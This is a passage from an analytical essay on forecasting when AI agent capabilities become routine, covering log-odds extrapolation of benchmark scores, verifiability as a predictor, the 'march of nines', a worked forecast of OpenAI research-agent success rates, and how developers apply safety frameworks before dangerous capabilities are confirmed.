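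These results don't show who is right about the more distant future. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Similarly, the AI Digest's readers who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is several decades away, while Lifland thinks it is much closer. A large part of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks reveal, so they could agree on every score for the next three years and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

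## How to judge whether a capability will become routine

A forecast of when an agent will do a bakery's taxes depends on several guesses about what lies between a benchmark score and the job. It helps to make them one at a time:

1. Write out the complete claim, including the success rate that the job needs. If the agent saves its user an amount S each time and an unnoticed mistake costs her C, it pays for itself when it fails less often than S/C. An owner who saves $400 on a return and would pay $4,000 for a bad one needs a success rate above 90%. If the bad one would cost $40,000, she needs 99%.
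2. Decide whether the capability is plausible, demonstrated or established today, and judge it by its weakest part. An agent with a measured success rate for people with one salary may have no measured rate at all for bakeries.
3. Find the nearest task that somebody has measured. It should resemble the job in length, in the information the agent starts with and in who judges the result.
4. Extend the trend on that task in log-odds, as described earlier, and widen the range quickly as the date gets further away.
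5. Adjust for the differences between the test and the workplace. Witkin quotes several that METR acknowledges in its own tasks: a program can score every one of them, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt.
6. Add the time that people and institutions will need to adopt the system.
7. State a probability and a date, together with the observation that would change them.

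The fifth step can often be made more precise by converting the gap between test and workplace performance into a delay. Suppose a tax agent gets 85% of returns right on the test and 70% right for real customers, a gap of 0.89 in log-odds. If the test score rises by 1.5 log-odds a year, the agent's performance for customers is about seven months behind its performance on the test. This calculation holds only if the gap stays the same size, an assumption Ramez Naam disputes for research tasks.

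Adoption doesn't always add to the total time, because a company can train its staff and argue with its insurer while people are still checking the agent's work, and may have finished by the time the agent is good enough. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over the work. This opinion fits the history of radiology much better than that of programming.

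### Features that should make the change quick

Some jobs pass from a first success to routine use much faster than others, and people who build AI systems have suggested several reasons.

The best-supported sign that a capability will become routine is that its results are easy to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good answer is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

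In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what AI will learn to do. He describes verifiability in terms of whether an AI can practise a task. To practise, it must be able to start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

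Wei's main evidence is that most of the benchmarks people have proposed are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. But he notes that a benchmark without the first four of his five properties would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains very few tasks that are hard to check, and it can't show that AI does worse on them. Better evidence came in 2026, when AI proved famous theorems that a computer could verify but didn't design any evaluation that METR's staff found useful. Wei also predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. The word "solvable" makes this hard to refute, because a defender can say that any problem AI hasn't solved is unsolvable.

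Some tasks that are easy to check have stayed difficult for models for a long time. Anyone can tell whether a model has read a clock correctly, but the best model on one test did so only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. Newer models may do better. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's own agents had estimated success rates of 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. Verifier's law would suggest the opposite order, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a status update is any good. Communication tasks may simply be easier. OpenAI's classifier may also count a plausible message as a success more readily than broken code, in which case the 69% is too high.

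For routine use, being able to check an AI's work during use matters more than being able to check it during training. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or tests. A developer could pay accountants for 10,000 correct tax returns and train an agent on them. But the bakery's owner has no answer key for her own return, and the surest way to check it is to do it again. Many everyday choices are also hard to check. The LessWrong forum post *my ai model delta compared to christiano* prompted a discussion of someone shopping for a fridge who can't easily verify which one is best by her own long-term values.

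A clear training signal is nearly the same feature from the developer's side. It isn't always enough, as METR found when it tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1% improvement had taken them roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to beat a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

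The speedrun is scored by time, which is a very clear measure. But each attempt uses expensive computing, and a 1% gain is hard to tell from luck. The contest therefore lacks both the inexpensive attempts that Karpathy asks for and the low noise that Wei asks for. Volunteers had also already found the easy improvements. For these reasons, the result limits the rule more than it refutes it.

How well people can tolerate a system's errors affects when they will use it, whatever its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that programmers adopted AI assistants despite their unreliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if nobody is watching. This is a sensible explanation of what happened in programming, although programmers also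 got tools that were unusually good at their work. Tolerance of errors is also not enough on its own, since very few homes have a robot that folds laundry even though a badly folded shirt harms nobody.

There is better evidence that access to context matters. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, experts compared the output of models and people without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models did well when the prompt contained everything they needed, and less well in occupations where people build relationships over time or have to work out what a client really wants. Those occupations differ in many other ways too. The experiment that removed information from programming and database tasks is stronger evidence, because the tasks were otherwise the same and the success rate fell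 sharply. Full information doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. In the British medical trial, models that received the whole case still chose the right action only 56% of the time.

The last feature is the absence of legal and physical obstacles. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He also expects other kinds of AI to face their own versions of driverless cars' problems with insurance, the law and people who put traffic cones on them. Waymo is a counterexample. It had to satisfy regulators and keep heavy machines from hitting people, but its taxis became routine in several cities before any agent could reliably do a small firm's books, a task that involves no machinery.

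So far nobody seems to have rated a list of tasks on these five features and then waited to see which became routine first. The milestones on AI Impacts' list that AI hasn't yet reached would make a reasonable set. For now, only checking, training signals and context have experimental support. The case for error tolerance and for legal and physical obstacles rests on a few historical examples, each with several possible explanations. Karpathy's "most predictive" and "a million times easier" are opinions.

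### Does every nine cost the same?

Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early driverless car around Palo Alto in about 2014, and thought the technology was very close. He explains the long wait that followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% has its second, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He recalls Tesla getting through two or three nines in his five years there.

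Raising a success rate from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 to its log-odds, and each further nine adds about 2.3. So if every nine takes the same amount of work, and the developer does the same amount of work each month, the log-odds will rise in almost a straight line, which is the trend forecasters already draw. Whether every nine does take the same amount of work depends on what causes the failures.

If a system has 100 equally common faults, engineers have to fix 90 of them to cut failures by a factor of ten, but only nine more to cut them by ten again, so each extra nine of reliability takes less work. Now suppose a few faults are common and many are rare, with the second most common causing a quarter as many failures as the first, the third a ninth as many, and so on. Engineers then have to fix about six faults for the first tenfold cut, 60 in total for the second and 600 for the third. Karpathy's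 claim that each nine takes the same amount of work falls between these two cases. His description of self-driving, with "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching", sounds more like the second case, in which each nine takes much more work than the last.

To test the claim, a developer would need to record its spending and its failure rate on the same kind of work over at least three nines. Karpathy offers only his memory of one project, and he wasn't sure how many nines it covered. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work to achieve, confirming it takes about ten times as many tasks as confirming the last one. An agent has to complete about 30 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 90% of the time, about 300 to show 99%, and about 3,000 to show 99.9%.

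Patel raised some good objections to the comparison with cars. Developers spent much of the decade teaching cars to perceive their surroundings, while today's models already have a good deal of perception and common sense. Using them in a new field might be more like moving a working driverless car to another city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still make a lot of mistakes and have gaps of their own, though he accepted that software can spread much faster than cars. Patel also made a point that favours Karpathy. A human driver has an accident about once in seven years, but an agent that writes code all day would do seven years' worth of work, and make a serious mistake, much sooner.

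### Nine research tasks in ten

The claim in this example is that AI agents will complete 90% of the research tasks people give them at OpenAI, when those tasks would take a person four to eight hours and nobody steps in to help. The capability is established, at a much lower rate, if one accepts figures that outsiders can't check. OpenAI estimates that the rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, based on an AI classifier's judgement of its own logs. In log-odds:

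March: ln(0.13 / 0.87) = −1.90

October: ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62

That is a gain of 1.28 in seven months, or 0.183 a month. A rate of 90% has log-odds of 2.20 and a rate of 99% has 4.60, so a straight line gives

(2.20 + 0.62) / 0.183 = 15 months

(4.60 + 0.62) / 0.183 = 28 months

The agents would reach 90% in about January 2028 and 99% in about February 2029. OpenAI has set a similar date, March 2028, for building an automated AI researcher, but a company's target isn't independent evidence that it will succeed.

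The dates depend on assumptions that we can't test with the two figures alone. The table shows how many months after October 2026 the agents would reach each rate if one assumption changed, and what rate to expect in April 2027.

| Assumption | 90% | 99% | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 15 months | 28 months | 62% |
| Researchers chose easier tasks; on March's mix, October's rate was 28% | 23 months | 41 months | 47% |
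| Researchers chose harder tasks; on March's mix, October's rate was 42% | 11 months | 22 months | 74% |
| Agents can never do 5% of the tasks | 18 months | Never | 61% |
| Agents can never do 10% of the tasks | Never | Never | 60% |
| Progress is twice as fast from now on | 8 months | 14 months | 83% |
| Progress is half as fast from now on | 31 months | 57 months | 48% |

(The April rates in the second and third rows are for March's mix of tasks, so OpenAI's published figure could be different.)

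Task selection could shift the dates earlier or later, because researchers may have learned which tasks suit the agents or may have been giving them more ambitious work.

A hard remainder is the most important possibility and the most difficult to detect. Researchers sometimes ask for things that are ambiguous or have no solution, and even a better model could not complete those. If they make up 10% of requests, the agents will never get above 90%. Yet the table's predictions for April 2027 are 62% if no tasks are impossible and 60% if 10% are, a difference too small to notice in data like these. Even in October 2027 the two predictions would be 83% and 77%. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot about the pace of improvement from a steady rise through the middle of the range, but hardly anything about the highest rate the agents can reach.

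The case for faster progress comes from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's models may have sped up similarly, but if so, its March and October figures already include some of the effect. Doubling the slope again assumes further acceleration, which is possible if agents keep getting better at helping to build their successors.

Any two points lie on a straight line, so the fit is no evidence that the trend is linear. Small errors in the two points also change the forecast a great deal. The agents would reach 90% in 23 months if the true rates were 16% and 32%, but in 11 months if they were 10% and 38%. OpenAI hasn't said how large its errors might be.

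The method does badly when checked against other figures in the same report. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% to 46%, a slower rise in log-odds than on the longer tasks. The straight line for these shorter tasks reaches 90% in 16 months, slightly later than the line for the longer ones. At least one of the lines must bend, because they cross after about 14 months. From then on, agents would be better at six-hour tasks than at three-hour ones, which could only make sense if researchers gave them very different kinds of work.

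Another method is to extrapolate the 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. By the rough calculation made earlier from these figures, it grew from 13 minutes to 16. At that pace it would take nearly seven years to reach about six hours, whereas the log-odds line reaches 80% on tasks of that length in 11 months. The seven years probably exaggerates the wait, given how uncertain the 80% horizons are, but such a wide gap between two estimates from the same four percentages shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of method.

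Adoption should be quick in this case. Infobae reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times, and nobody can closely supervise four agents while doing anything else. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. Other companies would need longer, since few have such patient experts or so much free computing. The claim also covers only tasks that a person has chosen and described. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers attributed nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people, though some pre-training researchers developed ideas for the later model in conversation with an agent.

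A reasonable forecast is a 30% chance that OpenAI's published rate for these tasks reaches 90% by the end of January 2028, and a 50% chance that it does so by the end of 2029. The first figure would be 50% if the straight line were the best guess and errors were equally likely in both directions. The impossible requests are a reason to go lower, but not much lower, because the forecasters have tended to underestimate AI since 2021. A 5% chance of reaching 99% by February 2029 seems generous.

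A published rate above 75% in April 2027 should raise the first probability to about half, and a rate below 50% should lower it to about 10%. Results on short tasks would be even more useful. If agents still can't complete nine in ten of the 15-minute jobs researchers give them, they are unlikely to complete nine in ten six-hour jobs. OpenAI could also remove most of the doubt about task selection by saving a few hundred real requests and running each new model on them.

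### When to act before a capability is established

A buyer can usually afford to wait for better evidence. If a capability is dangerous, it can make sense to act while it is only plausible, depending on the cost of the safeguard. Suppose that filters to block questions about weapons cost a developer $50 million a year and would prevent half of the attacks its model might otherwise make possible. If an attack would do $20 billion of damage, the filters are worth having when the yearly chance of one is above

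50 million / (0.5 × 20 billion) = 0.5%

No experiment could show that the chance is as low as 0.5%. Developers have therefore published rules, called safety frameworks, that state which safeguards each capability requires, and they test for the capability instead of the attack.

Anthropic first used its rules this way in May 2025. They required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but couldn't for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having concluded that the model could give such help. In one of its trials, participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. The safeguards included filters that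 block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development because it could be dangerous even before release. OpenAI acted on the Critical threshold in August 2026, when "preliminary evidence" suggested that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. From then on, researchers could run the model only in more secure environments.

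Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new one separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on regular public risk reports. It still has capability thresholds, including one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic's models have already crossed that threshold, based on her reading of METR's report. METR's estimate of the acceleration is very uncertain, so whether they have crossed it depends partly on how much uncertainty the threshold allows.

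Rules like these can reward weak evidence. A developer that tests carelessly can't rule anything out, so it adds safeguards and gets credit for being responsible. It then has little reason to pay for a trial that might show the safeguards were unnecessary, while the filters turn away some biologists with legitimate questions. This worry isn't only theoretical, because the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI.

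New models arrive faster than trial results, so a rule that required proof of danger would always apply to models that people had stopped using. The developer is also best placed to run the missing tests, so it seems fair that the developer, not the public, should bear the consequences of not having run them.

That reply is strong when the safeguard causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. OpenAI's restriction of Astra gives some evidence about the disruption. In the week after it, the computing power that OpenAI's researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but they moved work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The figures don't show how much the delay to Astra itself mattered, and a ban on releasing a model would be much more disruptive than a change of environment. For measures that drastic, a developer or a government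 should want better evidence than a failure to rule something out.

Developers still have an incentive to avoid good tests, but they can reduce it by announcing in advance what result would lead them to lift the safeguards. For biology, a developer could repeat the novice trial with a current model and relax the filters if the top of the estimated range for AI's benefit fell below a stated figure. The 2025 trial was too small for this because it couldn't have ruled out even a doubling.
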